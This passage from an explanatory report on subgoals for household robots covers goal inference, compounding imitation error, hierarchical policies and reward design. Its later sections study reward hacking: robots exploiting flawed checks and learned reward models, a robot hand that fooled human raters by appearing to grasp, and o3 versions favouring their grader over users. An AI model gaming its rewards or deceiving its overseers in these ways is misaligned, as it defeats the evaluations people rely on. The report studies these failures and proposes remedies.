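The number κ sets how strongly the model favours cheap plans. The cost is the kinetic energy of the movements, which the software estimates by simulating the person's body and the objects around it. The simulation includes gravity, so GenEA can recognise that someone is pulling out a lower block to let the ones above it drop into place. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal after watching what the person does:

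$$\Pr(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto \Pr(\text{actions} \mid R)\,\Pr(R)$$

Shah and colleagues tested GenEA on scenes of people building with blocks and crossing obstacle courses. Its answers were closer to human judgements than those of a simpler planner or ChatGPT 5.0. This is good evidence about how people interpret each other's actions, but a system that matches human judgement can still be wrong about what someone wants.

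The same reasoning shows when watching can help with the milk. Suppose an assistant starts with an 80 percent belief that the person still wants it. If forgetting the milk and deciding against it look identical, both goals make the actions equally likely, and the belief stays at 80 percent however good the camera is. But suppose the person takes out the carton, sniffs it and puts it back. If people do this 5 percent of the time when they still want milk and 60 percent of the time when they have changed their minds, the belief falls to

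$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

With either belief, "Would you like milk?" is a safer prompt than "You forgot the milk".

In these tests, GenEA chose from goals the researchers had given it. A task analysis could supply a similar list for the kitchen, such as making drinks with or without milk or sugar, but the list would not help if someone was boiling the kettle to fill a hot-water bottle.

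## Do robots given subgoals do better than robots trained end to end?

An assistant can use subgoals to follow what a person is doing, and a robot can also use them as instructions. One part of the robot's system chooses the next subgoal, such as a full kettle, and another moves the arm until the kettle is full. End-to-end imitation uses no named steps. Several research groups have recently compared the two approaches and found that subgoals help most on long tasks, although some robots seem to need them only while learning.

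### How small errors add up

The main argument for subgoals is that errors in imitation can compound. A robot that copies demonstrations learns what to do in the situations its demonstrators faced. If it tilts a full kettle a little too far, it may reach a position that no demonstrator was in, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose that a task has *T* steps and that, in the situations an expert would meet, the policy makes a mistake at each step with a probability of at most ε. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake, so a first mistake at step *t* spoils all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from then on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

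$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is one in a thousand, this comes to about 5 spoiled steps in a task of 100 steps, but about 500 in a task of 1,000.

Dividing the longer task into ten stages of 100 steps could reduce the total to about 50, because each stage would have its own limit of about 5. But this works only if every stage starts from a situation the policy knows, however the previous one ended. Naming a subgoal doesn't guarantee that. If the robot puts the kettle down at an odd angle, the next stage starts with the kettle at that angle.

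The worst case may also be far from typical. If a robot can recover from a slip within a few steps, its expected errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed DAgger, a way to teach recovery in which the robot acts and an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* goes further and proves that the amount of data needed for imitation doesn't have to grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of policies isn't too complex.

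Many roboticists still regard compounding error as a basic weakness of single end-to-end policies. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that favours robots that plan, act and check in a loop, argues that making such policies bigger will not be enough. The survey also found no evidence that any robot, with or without a planner, can work unattended for long periods across a broad range of tasks.

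### Slow planners and fast policies

Many current systems pair a slow model with a fast one. In Hi Robot, presented by the company Physical Intelligence in 2025, a vision-language model takes camera images and the person's request and produces a short command, such as "pick up a slice of bread". A separate policy turns the command and the camera images into arm movements many times a second. If the person interrupts with a correction, the slow model can change the next command. The company's π0.5, from the same year, uses one model for both jobs, first writing the next subtask and then generating the movements.

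Researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford used a similar design for surgery. In their SRT-H system (2025), an upper policy gives instructions and corrections in words, and a lower policy moves the instruments. In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the body, the robot successfully clipped and cut the duct and artery every time. This is impressive for a long and delicate procedure, but the eight successes alone don't show how much the instructions contributed.

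Subgoals can be written in PDDL, the planning language described earlier, instead of in sentences. In *TGPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a request and a text description of the house, then write a series of such subgoals. A planner works out the actions for each subgoal, starting from the state the previous one leaves behind.

*GHOST* (Krishna, Eisner and colleagues, 2026) uses positions as subgoals. Its upper network uses images with depth information to predict where the robot's gripper should be at the end of the current stage. It represents this position as four points: the base of the gripper, its two fingertips and the centre of the grasp. The software marks these points on the camera images, and the lower policy moves the gripper towards them. After a short burst of movement, the upper network predicts again, so the robot can respond if something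 has moved.

These forms of subgoal differ in how easily a person can check them. A PDDL subgoal such as "the pan is in the sink" describes a state of the world. A gripper position specifies only where the gripper should be, and a gripper can reach the right place without holding the sleeve it was supposed to fold. Figure's original Helix (2025) is even harder to check because its slow model passes its fast model a list of numbers that people can't interpret.

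### What a planner can leave out

Dividing the work may hurt performance because the policy may need information the planner doesn't pass on. For example, a command to pick up a mug may not specify whether to leave the handle free for the person who will drink from it. A single network that has learned the whole task could choose a grip that suits the handover.

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel et al., 2026) reports this kind of failure in a simulated kitchen. The robot had to put a kettle on a tray and then put a mug next to it. A policy trained to pursue only the current subgoal put the kettle on the tray, which met the first subgoal, but left no room for the mug. The robot then knocked the kettle off the counter while trying to put the mug down. In another task, it dropped a pan into the sink in a position where a sponge couldn't rest on top.

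Their alternative, VADAR, uses subgoals only during training, when the policy learns to choose actions that also help with later subgoals. On one of the three long kitchen tasks, loading a dishwasher, VADAR was the only method whose training converged. On the task with the pan and sponge, it succeeded nearly twice as often as the next-best method. On two shorter tasks, it did about as well as policies trained on one subgoal at a time. The long tasks used the same kitchen layout in every attempt, so these results don't show how well the robot would perform in an unfamiliar home.

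In another experiment on the pan task, Saxena and colleagues still gave a policy its current subgoal but trained it to value the later ones too, and it did almost as well as VADAR. This suggests that the original policy did worse mostly because it had learned to ignore what came next, not because it was told its current subgoal.

Physical Intelligence found something similar with π0.5. A version that learned to predict subtasks during training but skipped this step when controlling the robot came second only to the full model. Large models may therefore be able to track intermediate steps without writing them down. But both π0.5 and VADAR had learned from subgoals that someone else defined, so neither result shows that a model would find the right steps on its own.

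### Head-to-head comparisons

Krishna and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence from a real robot, comparing their two-level system with an ordinary end-to-end policy trained on the same robot demonstrations. In *Multi-Granularity Language-Guided Imitation Learning via Instruction Decomposition*, Chiu and Chu (2026) trained a policy in simulation with an instruction for each stage as well as one for the whole task, and also trained it to recognise which stage it was in. Liu and colleagues tested their planner on ten simulated household tasks that recombined familiar skills in new ways.

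| Study | Task | Attempts | Without subgoals | With subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues (real arm) | Put a plate on a table | 30 per method | 80% | 83% |
| | Hit the right pin with a hammer | 30 per method | 17% | 50% |
| | Fold a baby's onesie (five folds) | 30 per method | 10% | 80% |
| | Put a mug on a table (new combination) | 30 per method | 13% | 55% |
| Chiu and Chu (simulation) | Tasks that vary the goal | 20 per task | 63% | 78% |
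| | Tasks that vary the object | 20 per task | 88% | 95% |
| | Tasks that vary the layout | 20 per task | 74% | 74% |
| | Longer tasks | 20 per task | 48% | 64% |
| Liu and colleagues (simulation) | Recombined household tasks | 10 tasks | 23% | 36% |

Subgoals made little difference to placing a plate, which both robots could do, but a large difference to folding a onesie. The end-to-end robot completed four folds in 12 of its 30 attempts and the fifth in three of those 12. The robot with subgoals completed four folds in 26 attempts and the fifth in 24 of those. This fits the argument about compounding error, since the end-to-end robot did worst at the end of the task, when the cloth was probably furthest from anything in the demonstrations.

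The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of subgoals, because the upper network in GHOST uses depth information and a large pretrained image model, while the end-to-end policy learned to interpret images from scratch. Subgoals still helped substantially when Krishna and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with a tiny untrained one. The end-to-end policy was also small and learned from only 33 demonstrations of folding the onesie. A large model trained on thousands of hours of experience might do much better.

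Having two levels isn't enough. Krishna and colleagues tested MimicPlay, whose upper level passes down a learned code instead of a position. It folded the familiar onesie 47 percent of the time and never folded a new one. Their own system, trained on the same robot demonstrations and no extra videos, folded the new onesie 43 percent of the time.

Explicit positions also let Krishna and colleagues train the upper network on videos of people, because a human hand and a gripper have to reach roughly the same places even though they move differently. With 17 videos of someone folding the new onesie, the success rate rose from 43 to 57 percent, a difference of only four attempts that could easily be luck.

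The simulated results are more fragile. When Chiu and Chu added only the finer instructions, success on longer tasks fell slightly, from the ordinary policy's 48 percent to 46.5. The gain appeared only when the policy also had to recognise its current stage. It also depended on how often each kind of instruction came up in training, and a slightly different mix reduced success on the longer tasks from 63.5 to 53.5 percent.

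The content of the instructions mattered too. When Chiu and Chu replaced descriptions such as "Move the gripper towards the milk" with labels such as "Task 1. Step 1", average success over the four sets of tasks fell from 77 to 70.5 percent. The policy with no subgoals averaged 68 percent, so knowing where one stage ends and the next begins may help a little even without a description.

The test by Liu and colleagues has the advantage of using the same neural policy in both conditions. The policy attempted whole tasks in one and single skills, such as opening or pouring, in the other. But the two-level system also had a text description of the scene and ready-made navigation. The tasks put familiar skills in an order that no demonstration had shown, which should favor a planner.

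Liu and colleagues also report a larger gain on 50 tasks from the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark. Their subgoal planner produced successful plans 70 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a version they call "E2E". Despite its name, E2E is a language model that writes out a list of actions, without using camera images or producing motor commands. The result is good evidence that having a language model write subgoals and leave the actions to a planner produces better plans, but it provides little evidence about end-to-end imitation.

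### Copying the means or reaching the end

A robot may follow every step of a demonstration and still miss its purpose. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, test for this by showing a robot a video of a person doing a task and then putting the robot in a scene that differs from the video to a greater or lesser degree. They illustrate the four levels with someone steeping a teabag. The table pairs that example with the average success of four models on real robots, which did other tasks such as placing, pouring and folding:

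| What changes for the robot | Tea example | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The same teabag in the same place | 0.42 |
| The layout | The teabag is somewhere else | 0.42 |
| The object, but not its use | Loose tea instead of a teabag | 0.39 |
| The way the object has to be used | Matcha powder, which needs mixing instead of steeping | 0.29 |

All four models had trained on up to 45 other tasks and then received ten demonstrations of each new one. They made five attempts at each task and level, and people judged the videos without knowing which model they were watching. Zhou and colleagues conclude that current robots cope with a new layout or a similar object but struggle when they must achieve the same goal in a different way.

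Most of the models declined more gradually than the averages suggest. XSkill, the best model at the first three levels, fell from 0.56 to 0.29 at the last level and accounts for about two thirds of the drop in the average. The other three averaged 0.38 at the first level, then 0.36, 0.33 and 0.29.

XSkill learns a set of skills from videos of people and robots, without labels for the skills. On real robots, it beat ACT, a single end-to-end policy, by 49 to 35 percent on average over the four levels. In simulation, ACT beat XSkill by 84 to 73 percent. An intermediate layer of skills doesn't reliably beat a policy without one, even within the same benchmark.

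Zhou and colleagues did not test whether stated subgoals would help, but their test of π0.5 comes close. Because π0.5 takes instructions in words, they gave it a detailed written description of each video, including what each arm did in order and the purpose of the task. Its success still fell from 0.37 to 0.28 at the last level. They froze most of the model and trained only the part that generates movements, so this result may underestimate what π0.5 can do with such a description.

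A list of subgoals can also limit a robot to the demonstrator's method. In the tea HTA, subgoal 2 is "a clean cup holds one teabag", which a robot that has only matcha cannot achieve. A robot that also had the top goal could look for another way to meet it, as with the broken kettle and the saucepan, if the person is happy with matcha.

### Seven checks for two arms

For a subgoal to guide training, someone has to write a test that a computer can run. Saxena and colleagues publish theirs, including the tests for a simulated task called Transport. The first robot arm has to take an object, the payload, out of a bin with a lid. The second clears some trash out of another bin, takes the payload from the first arm and puts it there. The software runs seven checks:

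| Subgoal | Test |
|---|---|
| 1. Lid removed | The lid's handle has moved more than 0.08 m to the left of where it started |
| 2. Payload grasped | The first arm's gripper is in contact with the payload |
| 3. Payload lifted | The payload is more than 0.10 m above the table |
| 4. Trash grasped | The second arm's gripper is in contact with the trash |
| 5. Trash in bin | The simulator reports that the trash is in the trash bin |
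| 6. Payload handed over | The second arm is grasping the payload and the first is not |
| 7. Payload delivered | The simulator reports that the payload is in the target bin |

The subgoals are ordered much like the steps in an HTA plan. Subgoals 1 to 3 form one sequence and subgoals 4 and 5 another, and the two arms can work through them at the same time. Both sequences must be complete before the handover, and delivery comes last.

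These checks do very well on three of the four tests for a checkable goal. The researchers wrote them in advance, the simulator can observe everything they mention, and anyone who runs the code will get the same verdict. It is more doubtful that they meet the fourth test, sufficiency. A robot that lifted the lid straight off and put it behind the bin would fail the first check, because the handle would not have moved to the left. But a robot that slid the lid 9 cm to the left would pass, even if the lid was still in the way.

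The software also keeps a subgoal marked as complete for the rest of the attempt, so "payload lifted" stays true even if the robot then drops the payload. This works for a step that only has to happen once, but not for a state that has to last. In the kettle task, the researchers dealt with this by repeating the earlier condition, so the robot gets credit for putting the mug on the tray only if the kettle is still there.

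The exact position of a lid is available only in a simulator. To test whether training depended on such information, Saxena and colleagues had a vision-language model judge the intermediate subgoals in the pan task. The policy learned a little more slowly at first but reached a similar success rate. The simulator still determined whether the whole task had succeeded, so the policy always had one reliable signal.

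### Do subgoals make failures easier to find?

Subgoals might help engineers find out what went wrong, even if they didn't make robots more successful. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark for this purpose, which tests language models separately on interpreting a request as a goal, breaking the goal into subgoals, choosing actions, and predicting what each action will do. Existing data or software handles the other jobs during each test, so a failure must come from the job being tested.

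The tests revealed mistakes that an overall success rate would hide. Given the task of drinking water, some models made an open freezer part of the final goal, though opening it was at most a step on the way. A robot following that goal would have to leave the freezer open. Other plans failed because they left out a step, such as standing up before walking somewhere. Breaking a goal into subgoals was about as hard as choosing the actions. The 18 models are all from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the same tests would work on newer models.

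Dividing a robot into two levels, one that plans and one that carries out the plans, also helps researchers locate the cause of failures. In the household test by Liu and colleagues, 90 percent of the plans were feasible, but the robot completed only 36 percent of the tasks. Most failures therefore probably came from carrying out the plans, although a feasible plan can still be wrong for the request.

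Krishna and colleagues found that most of their robot's failures at folding towels came from its upper network, which had learned the task from videos of people. The lower policy had never seen a towel. When they retrained only the upper network, on a few demonstrations by the robot itself, success rose from 40 to 90 percent, which showed that the lower policy could already fold towels if it got the right positions. An engineer who looked only at the failed towels might have wasted weeks collecting more data on arm movements.

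Engineers can know where a robot failed without knowing why. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot may have had an old estimate of the cup's position, chosen an unsuitable grip, or moved too late. The log entry "cup not grasped" would fit all three causes, so engineers would need data from the sensors and the controller to identify the right one.

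The record can even point to the wrong stage. The robot that left no room for the mug passed "kettle on tray" and failed "mug on tray", so an engineer might try to improve how it places mugs. An analyst could prevent this by adding a condition to the earlier subgoal, such as enough free space for a mug, but only after foreseeing the problem or seeing it happen.

Few benchmarks test these abilities separately. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, examined 64 benchmarks and found that only five explicitly test whether a system can predict the effects of its actions, and only three test whether it can verify the outcome. The rest mostly report whether the robot completed the task, which it can do without detecting that the task is complete.

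### Who writes the subgoals?

None of these studies reports using a task analyst. Saxena and colleagues wrote their checks themselves. Liu and colleagues had a general-purpose language model write example subgoals, kept those that led to feasible and complete plans, and trained their own model on them. A planner can confirm that the subgoals are reachable, but for much of the data a language model also judged whether the finished plan did what the person asked.

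The other two studies used simple rules to divide robot recordings into stages. Krishna and colleagues started a new stage whenever the gripper opened or closed, and had people mark the stages in the videos of human hands. Chiu and Chu looked for moments when the arm was nearly still and the gripper was not opening or closing. GPT-4o then described each stage, and people corrected the descriptions. Chiu and Chu also trained the policy to recognise exactly four stages in every demonstration, whatever the task.

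Both rules take little effort to apply, but they can divide the same task in different places, and neither has much to do with the task's purpose. When a robot pours water over a teabag, its gripper stays closed from when it picks up the kettle until it puts it down. The gripper rule would treat all of this as one stage, although an analyst would be especially interested in the moment when the water covers the bag and there is still room for milk. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not work for continuous actions such as pouring and stirring.

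Physical Intelligence compared different sources of subgoals for its π0.5 model on the same robot. The model's own subtasks worked at least as well as commands from a human expert, while commands from GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, worked worst. This suggests that subgoals need to suit what the policy can do, and that a sensible description of the task may not be enough. But the human expert chose commands as the robot worked rather than analysing the task beforehand, and the scores measured how well the robot did the task, not whether another person could have checked the subgoals.

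A fair test of task analysis would give the same policy three sets of subgoals for the same tasks, one from a trained analyst, one from ordinary annotators and one from a language model. None of these studies ran such a test. The test would not be especially expensive, since robotics groups already pay people to annotate demonstrations.

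## What goes wrong when an assistant is rewarded for subgoals?

An engineer can tolerate a subgoal test that is sometimes wrong if it is only used to log why a robot failed. If the log records "lid removed" while the lid still blocks the bin, the engineer loses some time, but the robot's behavior doesn't change. When the same test determines the robot's reward, training tries thousands of variations and keeps whatever raises the total. If sliding the lid 9 cm to the left passes the test and is easier than taking it off, the robot will probably learn to slide it.

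*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the more a system optimises against a reward, the more accurate the reward has to be. Picking the best of ten recorded runs involves little optimisation, because the runs already exist and few will happen to exploit the reward's flaws. Training involves the most. Liang and colleagues tested 27 models that judge videos of robots. The best were good enough for choosing between whole runs, but none was reliable enough to reward a robot moment by moment.

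### A cup on a tray

Suppose a robot earns 1 point each time a cup reaches a tray. If it puts the cup down and leaves it there, it earns 1 point in total, but if it lifts and replaces the cup every ten seconds, it earns 6 points a minute for as long as it runs. Discounting later rewards doesn't solve this. If each cycle takes ten steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the loop is still worth about ten times as much as leaving the cup on the tray. The test correctly detects the cup reaching the tray each time, but the robot can undo the event and collect the reward again.

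In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) uses the case to introduce a remedy from the 1999 paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell.

The designer gives every state *s* a potential Φ(*s*), a number for how promising that state is. When the robot moves from *s* to *s*′, it earns an extra reward:

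$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let the potential be 1 when the cup is on the tray and 0 otherwise. The robot then earns:

| What the robot does in one step | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the cup on the tray | 1 | 0.99 |
| Leaves it there | 0 | −0.01 |
| Lifts it off | −1 | −1 |

With γ = 1, lifting the cup and replacing it earns −1 + 1 = 0, so the loop is worth nothing. The same thing happens with any potential, because the intermediate terms cancel over a run of *T* steps:

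$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The extra reward therefore depends only on where the run starts and ends. If γ is below 1 and the run goes on forever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero, and the robot earns the same total extra reward from a given starting point whatever it does.

Ng and colleagues also cover potentials for tasks with subgoals. In Klassen's account of one experiment, a simulated agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, which makes five subgoals. One potential was

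$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where *n* is the number of subgoals completed and *t* is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. If *t* is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The tea HTA also has five main subgoals, so a designer could use the same formula. A robot that tipped the brewed tea into the sink would lose the points it had gained for brewing it.

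Zhang and colleagues' household agent chooses its own goals and might repeatedly clean an already clean table. To limit the gain from repetition, their evaluator gives less credit each time the agent repeats a similar action, but it has to identify which actions are similar. A potential doesn't require this, because cleaning a clean table doesn't change the state.

### What does potential-based shaping guarantee?

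Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* to the reward for the real goal leaves the best policy unchanged. They also proved that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environments. Klassen adds that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal when *F* is added.

The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the state. With γ = 1, it also requires every run to reach a final state after which there are no more rewards. The potential of that final state should be 0. In the tray example, the robot then loses its point when the run ends. If the designer lets the robot keep the point, ending a run with the cup on the tray is worth an extra point, even if the real goal was to hand the cup to someone.

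The theorem also holds when the main reward misstates the goal. If the robot earns that reward for placing a cup within the person's reach, whether or not the cup contains tea, the best policy may be to deliver an empty cup. Shaping preserves that policy and may help the robot learn it faster.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different guesses about each action's value. The potential therefore acts like a first guess, and a bad one can mislead the robot for a long time, although enough experience should correct it.

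*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses without this guarantee. *ProgAgent* (2026) does use a learned estimate of progress as a potential, and it corrects for the high scores that unexplored states receive when they look familiar. But some robots learn from a progress score alone, with no separate reward for the real goal, so the theorem gives them no protection.

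### How far can the score and the outcome part?

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a red Lego brick and put it on another, with rewards for intermediate stages. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind recounted in 2020 that one version of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

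People had written that reward by hand. Developers now often use learned reward models, which watch a video and estimate whether the robot has succeeded or how far it has got. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, tested what happens when a robot trains against one. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They started with a robot that had learned from demonstrations and trained copies of it in simulation, some on the score from a reward model called Robometer and others on the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer was open. They then tried the policies on a real arm. A "wrong drawer" run is one that fails the task and opens the upper drawer further:

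| Training reward | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real arm: success | Real arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score, other objects reset | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The success rate alone would have made the Robometer-trained robot look good, and Robometer's own score would have been even more misleading. In simulation, that score rose by 0.137 for the robot trained on it and by 0.062 for the robot trained on the simulator's record, even though that second robot opened the right drawer more often and the wrong one less often. Another reward model, RoboReward-8B, had a similar effect.

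The reason is that Robometer gave wrong-drawer runs nearly the same credit as successes. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was only 0.32 because most failures made little progress. Training made both kinds of high-scoring run more common. In a simplified version of the formula Luo and colleagues use, the new frequency of an outcome *c* is proportional to its old frequency and grows exponentially with its average score:

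$$p_{\text{new}}(c) \propto p_{\text{old}}(c)\,e^{k r_c}$$

Here *k* is the strength of the training. If *k* were 2, for illustration, successes would rise from 17 to about 30 percent and wrong-drawer runs from 14 to about 23 percent, which is close to what happened.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. It scored a random success above a random wrong-drawer run only 54 percent of the time. The last row of the table shows a repair in which the software, after each simulated run, put every object the instruction didn't name back where it started. Robometer then scored the new images, and opening the upper drawer no longer earned any reward.

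The size of the problem can also depend on the layout. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and leave a similar cube alone. In one arrangement, training on Robometer's score raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent of runs. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, the same training eliminated wrong stacks. A robot may therefore pass its tests after training in one kitchen but learn something quite different from the same training in another.

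*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gave robots an even harder test. The robots started with random movements and had to learn 40 tasks using only a model's estimate of their progress. With the paper's own model, also called SOLE-R1, they reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed by giving high scores to robots that had not done the task. SOLE-R1 more often failed by giving scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from, which is safer because a robot that has learned nothing is easy to spot.

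Training SOLE-R1 only on expert demonstrations made it much easier to exploit. In a successful demonstration, later frames are nearly always closer to the goal, so a model can do well by tracking elapsed time. *Yuheng* (2026) notes that progress models trained this way overestimate progress in runs that stall or go backwards. Liang and colleagues found that a program that used only elapsed time got a perfect score on a common test of progress models.

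Related evidence comes from language models rather than robots. Højmark and colleagues (2026) found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run more often favored what they believed their grader wanted over what they believed their users or developers wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that when a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python", training cut the rate of correct answers from 85.6 to 0.6 percent.

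### Can a subgoal block a better method?

Even accurate subgoals can make a robot prefer the analyst's method to a better one. Suppose a tea robot earns 10 points for delivering the tea and loses 1 point a minute. It also gets 3 points for filling the kettle and 3 for boiling it. Using the kettle takes six minutes, while a boiling-water tap on the same counter takes two:

| How the designer pays for the kettle steps | Total with kettle | Total with tap |
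|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 4 | 8 |
| Two bonuses of 3 points | 10 | 8 |
| The same points as a potential, with γ = 1 | 4 | 8 |

The bonuses make the slower method worth more. With a potential, the robot earns the same 6 points along the way but loses them at the end, so the tap is still better. A potential only works if the final goal doesn't specify the method, because a robot whose final test requires a boiled kettle will still use the kettle. A robot that first learns to use the kettle may also never try the tap.

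Learned progress scores can favour a method without anyone intending it. Liang and colleagues point out that a score based on how closely the scene resembles the goal may fall when a robot draws back to get a better grip. A model that first writes out the remaining steps can allow for this, but if those steps are wrong, it will give a smooth and plausible score to the wrong procedure.

Another remedy is to train the robot with subgoals without rewarding it for completing them. Many robots train with a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow each action. Saxena and colleagues trained a critic to predict every subgoal as well as the final one, then chose the robot's actions using only the prediction for the final goal. The subgoals still improved learning. This is promising for task analysis, because a robot could use an analyst's steps to judge its situation but choose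 its method based on the final outcome. The evidence so far comes from simulated tasks.

### Harms that no subgoal mentions

Subgoals describe what should become true and usually leave out most of what should stay true. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) describe a video of a real robot pouring nuts from a cup onto a plate. Some nuts spilled, but two of the three reward models they tested kept raising the score as the cup emptied. In another video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl. All three models gave high scores, even though the instruction had said not to hit the bowl.

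Tian and colleagues also compared the models with people who had rated pairs of runs. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people about which run was better 72 to 77 percent of the time. On tasks that involved a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard, they agreed 52 to 62 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Missing sensors can't fully explain the lower agreement on tool tasks, because people noticed the problems without any data on force or touch. Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of failures in the training data.

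Written descriptions of common failures did little to correct one of the models, which used GPT-5. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks, and examples with a score for each moment improved it by about 10 percent on the hardest ones. The weak result for written descriptions suggests that pasting a SHERPA table into a prompt may not help much, although newer models may use such a table better. The table could still help engineers decide which failures to record.

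A designer can also add standing constraints, which are rules that must hold throughout the task, such as "no liquid leaves the cup". Breaking a constraint fails the run whatever else the robot achieves, whereas a penalty can be outweighed by other rewards. If delivering tea earns 10 points and a spill loses 2, a robot that can only deliver the tea by spilling some still gains 8 points. Tian and colleagues consider writing constraints in temporal logic, which would make them easier to debug than a learned score, but note that it has been hard to cover the full complexity of the real world this way.

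A constraint that is too strict can stop a robot from learning. Luo and colleagues tried cancelling the reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name. This failed on the drawer task because even successful runs nudged the other drawers slightly and so lost their reward. Allowing up to 20 mm of movement might have worked better, but someone would have to choose that limit.

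Success rates can also hide this kind of harm. After training on Robometer's score, the share of runs that opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm rose by 15.7 percentage points. Nearly a third of that increase came from runs that also opened the middle drawer and so counted as successes. If the upper drawer had held someone's medicine, the owner might not have called those runs successful.

Distress is harder to turn into a constraint because no household sensor measures it reliably. The assistant could be required to stop prompting when someone refuses, as one of COACH's users often did. That rule would be easy to check from a recording, but it wouldn't protect a person who is upset and says nothing.

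### When every step passes but the task fails

A robot can complete every subgoal and still fail if a later step undoes an earlier one. Liang and colleagues measured how much this matters by scoring real robot runs in two ways. One score included credit for every action the robot had completed, while the other excluded credit for actions whose results the robot later undid. The final scores differed in more than a third of the runs.

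In one run, a robot putting books back on a shelf knocked the shelf over after about 20 seconds. Five of the nine reward models shown for that run lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two finished with higher scores than before.

The obvious remedy is to test all the lasting conditions again at the end. The full tea goal does this by requiring the cup to be within reach and the kettle to be off at the same time. Learned judges are also better at this kind of check. For three of the models that Liang and colleagues tested, picking the run with the highest final score found the most complete run at least three quarters of the time, while picking at random did so less than half the time.

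A robot trained only on the final outcome gets no information about how to improve if it never succeeds. In one long task in a cluttered scene, Schroeder and colleagues found that the robot learned nothing from a reward for final success, while SOLE-R1's running score raised its success rate from 2 to a median of 12 percent. A sensible compromise is to make the final test the main reward and to reward subgoals only through a potential. The robot then gets guidance along the way but can't gain from completing subgoals that don't lead to the goal.

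A final test also can't detect harm that leaves no trace, such as a kettle swung past someone's face. Detecting it requires a constraint that applies throughout the task and a sensor that was recording at the time.

### Hidden tests and human review

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) suggests that a reliable progress model could serve both as a robot's reward and as a general evaluator of its behaviour. Using one model for both is risky, because the evaluation will miss the same errors that the reward missed during training. The robot whose Robometer score increased most had learned to open the wrong drawer.

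A hidden test avoids this by measuring something that never affects the reward. Luo and colleagues read the drawers' positions directly from the simulator, data the reward models had no access to. In a home, a designer might train a robot on camera images and test it with a contact sensor on each drawer. The test has to stay separate, because if engineers try 50 versions of a robot and keep the one that does best on the sensors, they are also optimising against the sensors, though more slowly.

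People can review a reward before training starts. Luo and colleagues propose running the starting policy, labelling each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the average score of each group. If wrong-object runs score higher than the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check correctly predicted the outcome of all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. It required labels for 120 to 512 runs, compared with the 5,040 runs involved in training once, so a person could label them by watching videos.

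The reviewer has to know which failures to look for, and an error taxonomy can help. SHERPA and HET both include acting on the wrong object, so an analyst who went through either list would probably have thought of the upper drawer. The studies covered only two tasks. Training can also produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed, so repeating the review during training would be prudent.

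Human reviewers can also be fooled. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand using people's judgements of short videos. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also have worked, but only if the reviewers looked at both views.
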